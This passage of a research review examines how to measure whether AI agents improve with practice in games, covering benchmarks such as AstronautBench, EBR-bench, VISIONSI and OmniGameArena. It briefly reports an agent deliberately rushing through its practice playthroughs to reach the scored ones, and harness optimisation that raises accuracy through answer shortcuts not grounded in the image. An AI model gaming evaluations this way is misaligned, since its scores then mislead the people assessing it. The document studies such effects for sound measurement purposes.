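Full history also did best in each of the other five games, although again with one run per game. It used about 52,000 tokens per step on Remnant, compared with 2,000 to 3,400 for the agents in the table with retrieval or short-term memory. Adding recent history to retrieval helped, perhaps because it let the agent keep track of small jobs such as collecting five logs. Asking the agent to reflect didn't help. With full history, reflection lowered world knowledge to 63.5%, but the extra text also filled the context window and ended the run early.

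Even the agent that kept its full history repeated actions the game had already rejected, though the error messages were still in its context. Because an agent can have the information it needs and not use it, a high score on the questions doesn't guarantee a positive $\Delta_t$.

### Playing better while answering worse

Zhang and colleagues also tested an agent that trained on its own experience as it played, so its weights were not frozen. They used a small model, Qwen3-4B, on an easier game called Mark, which has 17 stages. Before playing, the model answered 9.1% of the world-knowledge questions correctly. After 500 steps, the results were:

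| Memory | Stages completed | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Weight training and last five steps | 7 | 3.6% |
| Last five steps | 6 | 26.4% |
| Retrieval | 1 | 33.6% |
| Full history | 0 | 0.0% |

The agent that got furthest had almost the lowest knowledge score, and the retrieval agent had the highest score but completed only one stage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on game experience damaged the model's general language ability, known as catastrophic forgetting. If so, the trained agent may have known more about the game than it could express in its answers.

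The score of zero probably has a similar explanation. By the end of the run, the full-history agent was repeating a single action, and a model in that state may be unable to answer anything. The test could check for this by including some easy questions unrelated to the game. If an agent answers these correctly before a run but not afterwards, its low score on questions about the game doesn't show that it knows little about the game.

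The table is weaker evidence about the value of weight training, because the trained agent finished only one more stage than the agent with the same short-term memory and no training, and each result comes from a single run.

### Correct answers without looking

An agent can also answer correctly without seeing anything relevant. Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Answering Without Arriving*, asked a small VLM to find an object in a simulated house and then answer questions about what it would have passed on a set route. In 200 episodes, the agent never reached its target and travelled about a metre on average, but it still answered 45.5% of the 800 questions correctly.

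The same model scored 45.4% without any images and 39.0% when it saw only the answer choices, compared with 33.0% expected from guessing. Much of the information therefore came from the wording and from general knowledge of houses. When Garg and colleagues gave the model images from a replay of the correct route, the score rose to 57.4%, so the agent could have done better if it had collected that evidence.

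The number of images supplied can reveal the answer even if the model ignores their content. On questions about how many rooms the route crossed, this number equalled the correct answer 59.5% of the time. To attribute correct answers to memory, an experimenter should therefore also test the questions without images, and with a number of images unrelated to the answer.

A strong model can gain much more from looking. In *Seeking in Space* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 44.1 without images and 74.0 when it explored for itself. It scored 70.1 with images from a random walk, so most of the gain came from seeing the place rather than from choosing where to look.

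### Evidence for each answer in Outer Wilds

*AstronautBench* (Yu and Tian, 2026) requires an agent to support its answers with its own recorded play. It uses *Outer Wilds*, a 2019 game about exploring a small solar system. After about 22 minutes, the Sun explodes and the world resets. Only the player's knowledge survives, so a gain from one loop to the next is improvement across episodes.

Players can get into many of the game's closed places by using what they have learned. For example, an electrical layer blocks the core of one planet, but a player who has learned that jellyfish insulate against electricity can ride through inside one. The agent sees the game as images and keeps notes that refer to the recorded frames. Its weights are frozen.

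After every loop, Yu and Tian asked the agent the same 164 questions, which they had written from a fan wiki. The agent could consult its notes and old frames, and it could reply that it lacked evidence. For each answer, it cited up to three stretches of play, giving the loop, the frames and the agent's position for each. A program checked that the frames existed and that the position matched the recording. Two models then separately judged whether the answer was correct and whether the cited frames supported it.

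With GPT-6.1 Sol as the planner, correct answers rose from 24 (14.6%) after the first loop to 44 (26.8%) after the eighth. Other measures followed different paths in the later loops:

| Measure | After loop 3 | After loop 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 34–35 | 44 |
| Correct answers supported by cited evidence | 21–25 | 26–30 |
| Places reached | 44 | 57 |
| Rumor facts revealed | 9 | 9 |
| Records in memory | 618 | 1,046 |

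The ranges come from differences between the two judges. Rumor facts are entries in the ship's log about places the player has heard of. The agent revealed none after loop 3, so counting them alone would suggest that it had stopped learning, while its growing memory would suggest steady progress.

The share of correct answers supported by the evidence fell from 75% to 79% after the first loop to between 59% and 68% at the end. The total number of correct answers grew by 20, but supported answers account for only 8 to 11 of these. The agent may have taken the rest from its training data, but it could also have learned a fact during play and cited the wrong frames. Conversely, a model that already knew a fact could find frames in its recording that support it.

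After loop 3, the agent gave 21 newly correct answers, 12 of which cited only earlier loops. The total number of correct answers rose by only 10 over the same period, so the agent must also have lost 11. It might have come to understand old evidence better, but some of the new correct answers may reflect variation in how the model answered from one loop to the next.

It is unclear why the agent found no more rumor facts. Yu and Tian suggest that the cause could be its planning, the limited time or its unreliable controller, a separate small model that carried out a fifth of the actions. The agent also answered none of the ten questions about procedures, such as how to pass the electrical layer. It may have known a fair amount about the game's characters and places but not how to get into the closed areas.

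Yu and Tian's combined score adds one point for a correct answer with support, subtracts one for a correct answer without it, and gives zero for a wrong answer. A wrong answer therefore scores higher than a correct one with a poor citation. By the stricter judge's count, the combined score fell from 7.3 to 4.9 on a scale that runs up to 100, even though supported answers rose from 18 to 26. Separate counts of supported and unsupported correct answers are more useful.

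### Evidence drift

If an agent keeps whatever notes lead to correct answers, it may gradually rely less on what it sees. *VISIONSI* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) studied this in small VLMs with frozen weights. The models answered questions about single images from areas such as driving and robot manipulation, and drew boxes around the parts they identified as relevant.

Jin and colleagues define evidence drift as a change to the harness that makes the model's answers more accurate but the boxes it draws less accurate. They scored the boxes by dividing the area where the model's boxes and human-drawn ones overlap by the total area they cover together. A perfect match scores 100%, and boxes that don't overlap score zero.

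Jin and colleagues first examined GEPA, a method that rewrites an agent's instructions and keeps versions that answer more training questions correctly. Across three models, GEPA raised accuracy on new questions by 7.3 percentage points. When they heavily blurred the images for both the original and the revised instructions, GEPA still raised accuracy by 3.8 points, so about half the improvement didn't depend on seeing the image clearly.

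In one case, the question was what a bus was made of. Both harnesses led to the answer "metal", but the revised harness's answer came with a box around a nearby bicycle. The revised harness's instructions gave "metal" as an example answer for questions about materials. As the blur increased, the original harness's answer changed to rubber or plastic, while the revised one's stayed "metal".

Shortcuts like this may not explain all of the remaining gain, because better instructions on how to phrase an answer would also help with blurred images. Jin and colleagues compared the original and final harnesses in 20 combinations of model and subject, and found drift in only 7, where GEPA raised accuracy but made the boxes worse.

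Their remedy, VISIONSI, also rewards boxes in the right place, without using human-drawn boxes for training. The VLM receives the correct answer and marks a reference region that should support it. The method then measures the model's confidence in that answer, as log-odds $\ell$, with the image clear, with all of it blurred and with only the reference region blurred. From these it calculates

$$r = \max(0,\ \ell_{\text{clear}} - \ell_{\text{all blurred}}), \qquad m = \frac{\ell_{\text{clear}} - \ell_{\text{region blurred}}}{r}$$

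where $r$ is how much the answer depends on the image and $m$, limited to between 0 and 1, is how much of that dependence comes from the reference region. If $r$ is zero, so is $m$. The two combine into a weight $w = m\tanh(r/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the typical positive value of $r$ in the training set. A harness then earns

$$\frac{A + w \times \text{overlap}}{2}$$

on each question, where $A$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the overlap is between the model's box and the reference region.

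Suppose blurring the whole image lowers the log-odds from 3 to 1, and blurring the region lowers them to 1.5. Then $r = 2$ and $m = 0.75$, and with $\tau = 2$ the weight is about 0.57. A correct answer scores 0.64 if its box has an overlap of 0.5 with the region, and 0.50 if the box misses it. If the image made no difference to the answer, the two scores would be the same.

Across four models and five subjects, adding VISIONSI to GEPA raised average accuracy from 58.7% to 67.0% and box overlap from 36.4% to 47.2%. Most of the accuracy gain may come from the part of the method that groups similar questions and writes instructions for each group, rather than from the visual reward. On the robot task with one model, removing the visual reward lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points but cut box overlap from 37.3% to 16.6%.

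More accurate boxes don't prove that the model used those parts of the image to answer. A second blur test gives better evidence. On the robot task, blurring the images reduced accuracy by 4.9 points more with VISIONSI than with GEPA alone, so the answers with VISIONSI depended more on the image.

These agents learned from 150 training questions with known answers and were not acting in a continuing world. A Pokémon agent has no answer key, so it couldn't use VISIONSI directly. But an experimenter could borrow the blur test by running the memory-erasure test with both clear and blurred screenshots. In Continual Harness, they would also have to hide the text map, since the agent could otherwise use it to navigate.

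An agent that has memorised its route through a cave may do well even with blurred screenshots, and this is not a fault while the cave stays the same. The experimenter could also close a passage and see whether the agent relies on its notes or on the screen. *Theory of Space* (2026) includes a similar test, in which the surroundings change and the agent has to correct its mental map.

### Asking questions during a run

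*Theory of Space* also has agents write out their map at any point during exploration. In a long game, an experimenter could ask questions every 1,000 steps. As with repeated matched probes, temporary copies of the agent would answer them, so the original would learn nothing from the questions.

Each question needs its own copy of the agent, because one question can reveal the answer to another. An agent asked which key opens the cellar, for example, learns that there is a cellar and that it is locked. The harness must also keep the answers out of any log that a Refiner reads. The experimenter can ask the same questions each time, as long as the answer key is updated when the game changes.

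The agent shouldn't know that the questions are coming either, because it might take notes for the test. Yu and Tian told one of their agents about the questions and gave it a knowledge base. It reached 57 places, compared with 47 for an agent with neither. They acknowledge that the difference can't be credited to the knowledge base alone.

In published games, subtracting the blank agent's score doesn't remove all the effects of prior knowledge. A character's name in the agent's notes may trigger recall of a walkthrough, which would let the agent answer questions about places it has never seen. Giving the blank agent the game's title and main names would reduce this advantage. AstronautBench reports no score from before the first loop, so its initial 14.6% could include both prior knowledge and what the agent learned in that loop.

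Generated games reduce the problem. Zhang and colleagues questioned models before play and discarded any game if the models answered too well. But GPT-5 both wrote and played the games, so it may have found their rules easier to guess than another model would.

Free-form answers need a judge, and unanswered questions can inflate the agreement rate between judges. In AstronautBench's run with Gemini 4 Argon as the planner, the two judges agreed on 97.6% of questions, but the agent had left about 94% unanswered, and Yu and Tian counted those as agreement. The judges agreed only 61.8% of the time on whether the evidence supported a correct answer. The judges were also the same two models that served as planners, and Yu and Tian did not compare them with human judges.

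A judge that makes mistakes at a constant rate usually understates learning. Suppose it accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. A real rise from 20% to 40% correct then appears as a rise from 26% to 42%. But if the agent's answers become more fluent but no more accurate, and the judge starts to accept 20% of the wrong ones, the score rises from 26% to 34% with no learning. People could check for this by marking a sample of early and late answers in random order. A program can instead mark answers about facts stored in the game's memory, such as which doors are open.

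## Replaying the same game from the start

Questions can show what an agent knows, but not whether it plays any better for knowing it. One way to find out is to send the agent back to the beginning with its notes and let it play the same game again. The reset takes away its strong creatures, its money and its half-finished work, and every attempt meets the same obstacles in the same order. If $M_k$ is the agent's memory after $k$ attempts, the gain from practice is

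$$R_k = \mathbb{E}[G \mid x_0, M_k] - \mathbb{E}[G \mid x_0, M_0]$$

where $x_0$ is the starting state and $G$ is the score for a complete attempt. This resembles $\Delta_t$, but both agents begin at the start of the game instead of in the middle of a run. AstronautBench's time loop is a replay of this kind, whereas the restart control carries nothing over.

The method has two drawbacks. It measures improvement across episodes rather than within one, and any gain may come from a remembered solution. Suppose a maze has ten junctions with two exits each. An agent that guesses takes five wrong turns on average the first time. If it writes down the right exits, it takes none the second time, but in a different maze it will average five again.

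### Ten playthroughs of an obscure board game

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built a benchmark in which models replay Earthborne Rangers, a board game played mostly with cards. The player explores a wilderness, deals with creatures and obstacles, and pursues objectives. Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it, and because it demands little spatial reasoning (*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, 2026). One playthrough covers the first five days of the game's campaign, offers 21 objectives, and takes an experienced person two to four hours.

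In EBR-bench, the agent reads the game as text. It can also look at an image of the map, but models with weak vision can use a text-based route finder. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can learn from practice, and shows very little about learning from images.

According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a standard run has ten playthroughs. The first eight are for learning, and the score is the better of the last two. The agent has this information, so it can experiment early on. Between playthroughs, it keeps a directory of notes and whatever remains of its conversation. For most models, the harness condenses the conversation at 250,000 tokens, which happens several times per playthrough. As a result, a detail from the third playthrough reaches the ninth only through a summary or a note.

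In July 2026, no model improved over repeated playthroughs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played the game up to 30 times in a row, and their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 objectives that one experienced player had reached. Newer models scored higher than those of a year earlier, but they already did so on their first playthroughs.

Much of the trouble was with fatigue, the game's form of damage. Fatigue moves cards from the player's deck to a separate pile, and the day ends when the deck runs out. Epoch AI's figures fit a 24-card deck that loses one card a round in ordinary play and $f$ more to fatigue:

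$$\text{rounds per day} = \frac{24}{1+f}$$

An expert keeps $f$ at about 0.6 and gets 15 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 averaged an $f$ of 2.1 and got 7.7 rounds, not much better than the 5.3 rounds of random play. At that rate, 30 playthroughs contain more than 1,100 rounds, so the agents had plenty of chances to notice the problem.

They also explored very little. The player builds a new deck before each playthrough, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. There are 32 broad types of deck, but the agents used their most frequent choice in at least half of their exploratory playthroughs. In some runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro deliberately ended its last four learning playthroughs as fast as it could, to get to the ones that counted.

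Poor notes were only part of the explanation. Agents given a guide with an experienced player's advice gained just 2 to 3.5 objectives. A more specific guide later helped more, so good notes can probably help more than the first result suggests. Still, agents that gain so little from expert advice can't be expected to gain much from their own notes.

### How much later models gained

A flat or rising series of scores is hard to interpret when the agent is free to experiment in the early playthroughs. At the end of July, Epoch AI therefore added a control in which a fresh agent gets only two playthroughs, with instructions to score as high as possible immediately. The learning score is

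$$L = \mathbb{E}[\max(G_9, G_{10})] - \mathbb{E}[\max(G'_1, G'_2)]$$

where $G_9$ and $G_{10}$ are the last two scores of a ten-playthrough run and $G'_1$ and $G'_2$ are the scores of the fresh agent. Each side takes the better of two attempts, so this selection doesn't automatically favour the longer run. The fresh agent can still use notes from its first playthrough in its second, which makes $L$ a slightly conservative measure of practice.

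An audit by Generality Labs at the end of July found that agents filled their notes with anecdotes and left contradictions unresolved. Learning scores at that time were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, according to Epoch AI, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one experimental setting, and other frontier models had gained two to three. Later, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Benjamin Ou named Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

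It is unclear why Opus 5.5 doesn't count as the first, since five objectives is almost a quarter of the total. Its gain may have come from one of the benchmark's side experiments. In one, a lead agent can hand playthroughs to up to four helpers. In another, the agent is allowed to use a card that the standard version has banned since September.

The ban followed a jump in GPT-6 Astra's scores. According to the Epoch AI page of Benjamin Ou, a co-author of the benchmark, Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting this one card, which lets a player avoid most problems with fatigue and travel. The best human player in Epoch AI's tests used it too. The ban did not significantly change the scores of several other leading models, which had not worked out how to exploit the card.

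Such a trick counts as learning only if the agent finds it through play, for example by discovering the card's power in its fourth playthrough and writing it down. If the agent spots the power in the card list before playing, it would do just as well with two playthroughs as with ten, and its learning score would be about zero. It could get the same high score in its last two playthroughs either way, so the public leaderboard score can't be used to measure $L$.

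Gains of two or three objectives also need many runs to confirm. Epoch AI now samples each model's score five times. If the scores in each condition had a standard deviation of 3 objectives, which is an invented figure, the difference between two averages of five would have a standard error of

$$3\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5}+\tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 1.9$$

A gain of 2.5 could then easily be chance, while a gain of 5 probably would not be.

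Memory settings affect scores about as much as practice does. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points (2.8 objectives) higher when the harness condensed its conversation at 250,000 tokens rather than when its context window was nearly full. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the smaller limit. The learning score compares runs with the same setting, but longer runs go through more rounds of condensing, so a poor setting could make a model appear to learn less than it can.

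### How people improve with practice

Epoch AI also paid 15 people to play under similar conditions, through a text interface built on the same game engine. Two dropped out. The participants came from the researchers' networks and varied in their experience with games in general and with this one. They could spend up to 60 hours on the game.

People can't forget what they have learned, so their later scores can't be compared with those of a fresh player, as an agent's can. Epoch AI instead measures human learning by subtracting the better of a person's first two scores from the better of their last two. This could overstate human learning, because people knew that their early playthroughs didn't count, whereas the fresh agents were trying to score from the start. Judging by the records of play, however, participants seem to have tried in earnest from the beginning. Those who already knew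 the game had less left to learn, which lowers the measured human gain. The finding that models now learn almost as much as people is therefore approximate, and it is based on only 13 people.

Final scores can also miss changes in how someone plays, because a player may see further ahead than before and still lose to a stronger opponent. A study by Yingying Guo and four co-authors, described in a Japanese digest (Fukai, 2026, *Guo ら*), measured the choice of moves instead of wins. Thirty-two students played 709 matches of three competitive games, about 22 matches per student, and the study applied the same analysis to four self-evolving AI agents.

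Within about ten matches, people generally shifted from moves that gained the most immediately to moves that paid off later. The measures of behaviour improved for 11 of 12 people in one game, 10 of 11 in another and 8 of 9 in the third. If each person had been equally likely to get better or worse, at least 29 of the 32 would improve in only about one in 800,000 studies. Luck is therefore not a plausible explanation, provided that Guo and co-authors chose their measures before seeing the results.

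The agents' improvements were brief and tended not to continue. Guo and co-authors attribute this more to the agents' failure to turn their reflections into reusable changes in behaviour than to a lack of reflection. The agents in EBR-bench had a similar problem in July, when even an expert's guide helped them only modestly. More recent models seem to have less trouble with this, so the four agents' results may not describe the best systems at the end of 2026.

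### Rounds of reflection in new visual games

*OmniGameArena* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language agents, which have to learn from screenshots, on 12 games that the researchers built in a commercial game engine to limit the role of prior knowledge. The games include obstacle courses, a shooting game, duels, and delivery jobs for two cooperating agents. A representative model shown only screenshots could not name any of these games, although it described the mechanics of half of them. It recognised every game in two existing collections.

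The agent sees recent frames and sends keyboard and mouse commands. Its weights are frozen, and it plays several episodes with the same written advice. Then another model, the reflector, reviews the recordings, lists what went wrong and drafts new advice. A separate judge rejects drafts that contain memorised map details or contradict the list of failures. The agent uses the approved advice, which is at most 1,200 tokens long, in the next round of episodes. The reflector also keeps a notebook of facts, which the agent never sees. If a round scores less than half the best score so far, the harness returns to the best earlier advice.

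Lin and colleagues plotted the average score of each round for four of the strongest agents. All four later beat their first-round average, which they got without advice, but their scores usually peaked in the middle rounds instead of at the end.

The reflector may have spoiled good advice by continuing to edit it, but noise alone can also produce a peak before the last round. If an agent's ability never changed over seven rounds, each round would be equally likely to have the highest score. The peak would come before the last round six times out of seven, and it would be higher than the first round's score just as often. Scores in these games vary a lot. In a survival game called LastStand, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.416 without advice on a scale from 0 to 1, with a spread of 0.257 between episodes. If that spread is a standard deviation, an average of five episodes has a standard error of about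 0.11.

An experimenter could separate the two explanations by saving the advice from every round and replaying each version in a fresh batch of episodes. Advice from the middle of the curve would do well again if it was good, but would fall back towards the average if the round had just been lucky. The replays also need to include episodes without advice, because the original first round could have been unlucky.

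### From 107 to 446 in Doodle Jump

*Acting by Intent, Reacting by Sight* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reports a bigger gain, with an agent that learns quick reactions for fast games. One is Doodle Jump, in which the player steers a bouncing character from platform to platform and the score is the height reached. A VLM that thinks for 25 seconds before each action is far too slow for many of these games, so the paper's harness, ViCoR, lets the model prepare its reactions in advance.

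The model crops a small picture of an object, such as a green platform, from a stored screenshot. It then writes a short program that decides when a platform is worth steering towards and what advice to give. During play, a detector searches each frame for the picture. When it finds a match, the harness sends the advice and a close-up view to the same model with its reasoning switched off, and the model picks an action or does nothing. This takes 1.67 seconds on average. Later, with its reasoning switched on, the model compares views from before and after the action and can revise the program.

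The agent keeps these reactions from one episode to the next, along with its notes and an archive of full-resolution screenshots. All the weights stay fixed. It played five episodes of each of six games, starting with no notes or reactions, once with low reasoning effort and once with high. These are the scores in three of the games:

| Game | Effort | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Episode 5 |
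|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doodle Jump | Low | 107 | 426 | 403 | 431 | 446 |
| Doodle Jump | High | 440 | 467 | 61 | 500 | 420 |
| Pac-Man | Low | 590 | 640 | 220 | 120 | 120 |
| Pac-Man | High | 220 | 120 | 120 | 420 | 420 |
| Snake | Low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Snake | High | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 1 |

The score rose from 107 to 446 in a single run with one random seed. Nearly all of the rise came between the first and second episodes, after the agent had set up its steering reaction, and the next three scores stayed above 400, as one would expect if the reaction worked. But with high effort, the agent scored 440 in its first episode with nothing stored, so 107 may not be typical of a first episode. Running a few dozen first episodes with empty memory would show how unusual 107 is.

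The other games don't show the same trend. Across all 12 runs, the fifth score was higher than the first in three, lower in six and equal in three. Average progress towards the games' targets fell from 34% to 32% with low effort and from 45% to 30% with high effort. These results don't support a general claim that the agent improves from episode to episode, though one run per condition is too few to show that practice made it worse.

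Zhou and Zhang's main result is that ViCoR averaged 80.4% progress across 17 games, compared with 66.5% for the best alternative. This doesn't show that the agent improved from one episode to the next, because quick reactions can raise its scores in every episode, including the first. The averages are also hard to reconcile with the separate episodes. On Stack, a game about piling up blocks, the high-effort agent scores 93.3% in the main results, but its five listed episodes average 18.7%.

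In Doodle Jump, the high-effort agent made the condition for its steering reaction too narrow, and its third episode ended at 61. It noticed the drop, revised the condition and reached the target of 500 in the next episode. Because the game reset, the mistake set the agent back by only one attempt, and it began the next from the same position.

### Practising on one game and testing on another

A remembered solution doesn't help in a game the agent has never played, so researchers can let an agent develop its notes or harness on one set of games, then measure the benefit on another set without revising them further. In the maze example, the list of exits would be useless in the second maze, but a rule such as "mark each dead end" would still help.

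Lin and colleagues tested their agents' final advice on altered versions of the games. A gain on the original game did not reliably predict a gain on the altered one, even though the judge screened out advice based on memorising the map. Advice can be too specific without naming any location, for instance by recommending a jump timed for one arrangement of platforms.

EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games* reports a larger test with ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of visual games without instructions. Researchers from Amazon and two German universities had language models improve agent harnesses on a set of development games, then tested the harnesses on held-out games. Over 2,025 evaluations, the average gain on the unfamiliar games was 2.80 points (95% confidence interval: −1.44 to 7.35). The harnesses may have helped considerably or hurt slightly,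 so the study neither establishes transfer nor rules it out.

### From a replay to a single run

To gain from a replay, an agent has to notice something useful, store it in a form that lasts, find it again and act on it. It needs the same abilities to improve through its notes within one episode. The recent EBR-bench results therefore make such improvement more plausible than it seemed in July, at least for agents that read text.

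However, an agent may learn a lesson too late to use it in the same run. In Earthborne Rangers, the player chooses a deck before the first day, so an agent that discovers on the second day that its deck is weak can act on this only after a reset. A lesson about fatigue, by contrast, applies in every remaining round. The learning score combines the gains from both kinds of lesson, so an agent could gain five objectives by choosing better decks without improving during a playthrough.

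Conversely, an agent can improve within every episode and still have a learning score of zero. Suppose it works out how to avoid fatigue on the first day of each playthrough but never writes it down. Its tenth playthrough is no better than its first, and its score is zero because the fresh agent learns just as quickly. The high-effort Doodle Jump agent may be an example, if it built its steering reaction early enough in the first episode to use it in that episode.

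Replays also make experiments unusually low-risk. An agent with eight practice playthroughs can try a terrible deck in one of them without hurting its evaluation. In a single long run, each experiment affects the rest of the run, so the agent may reasonably explore less and learn less. Unless the run keeps returning to the same situations, the agent also needs lessons that still work in new ones. Gains on altered or unfamiliar games are therefore more relevant to predicting improvement within a run than gains on the game the agent practised.

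A memory-erasure test in EBR-bench would be even more direct. An experimenter could start two agents, one with its memory erased, from a playthrough saved at the start of the fourth day, so that both have the same deck and the same two days left. It would be useful to measure fatigue per round as well as objectives completed, because fatigue can be measured every round, while an agent may complete only a few objectives in two days.
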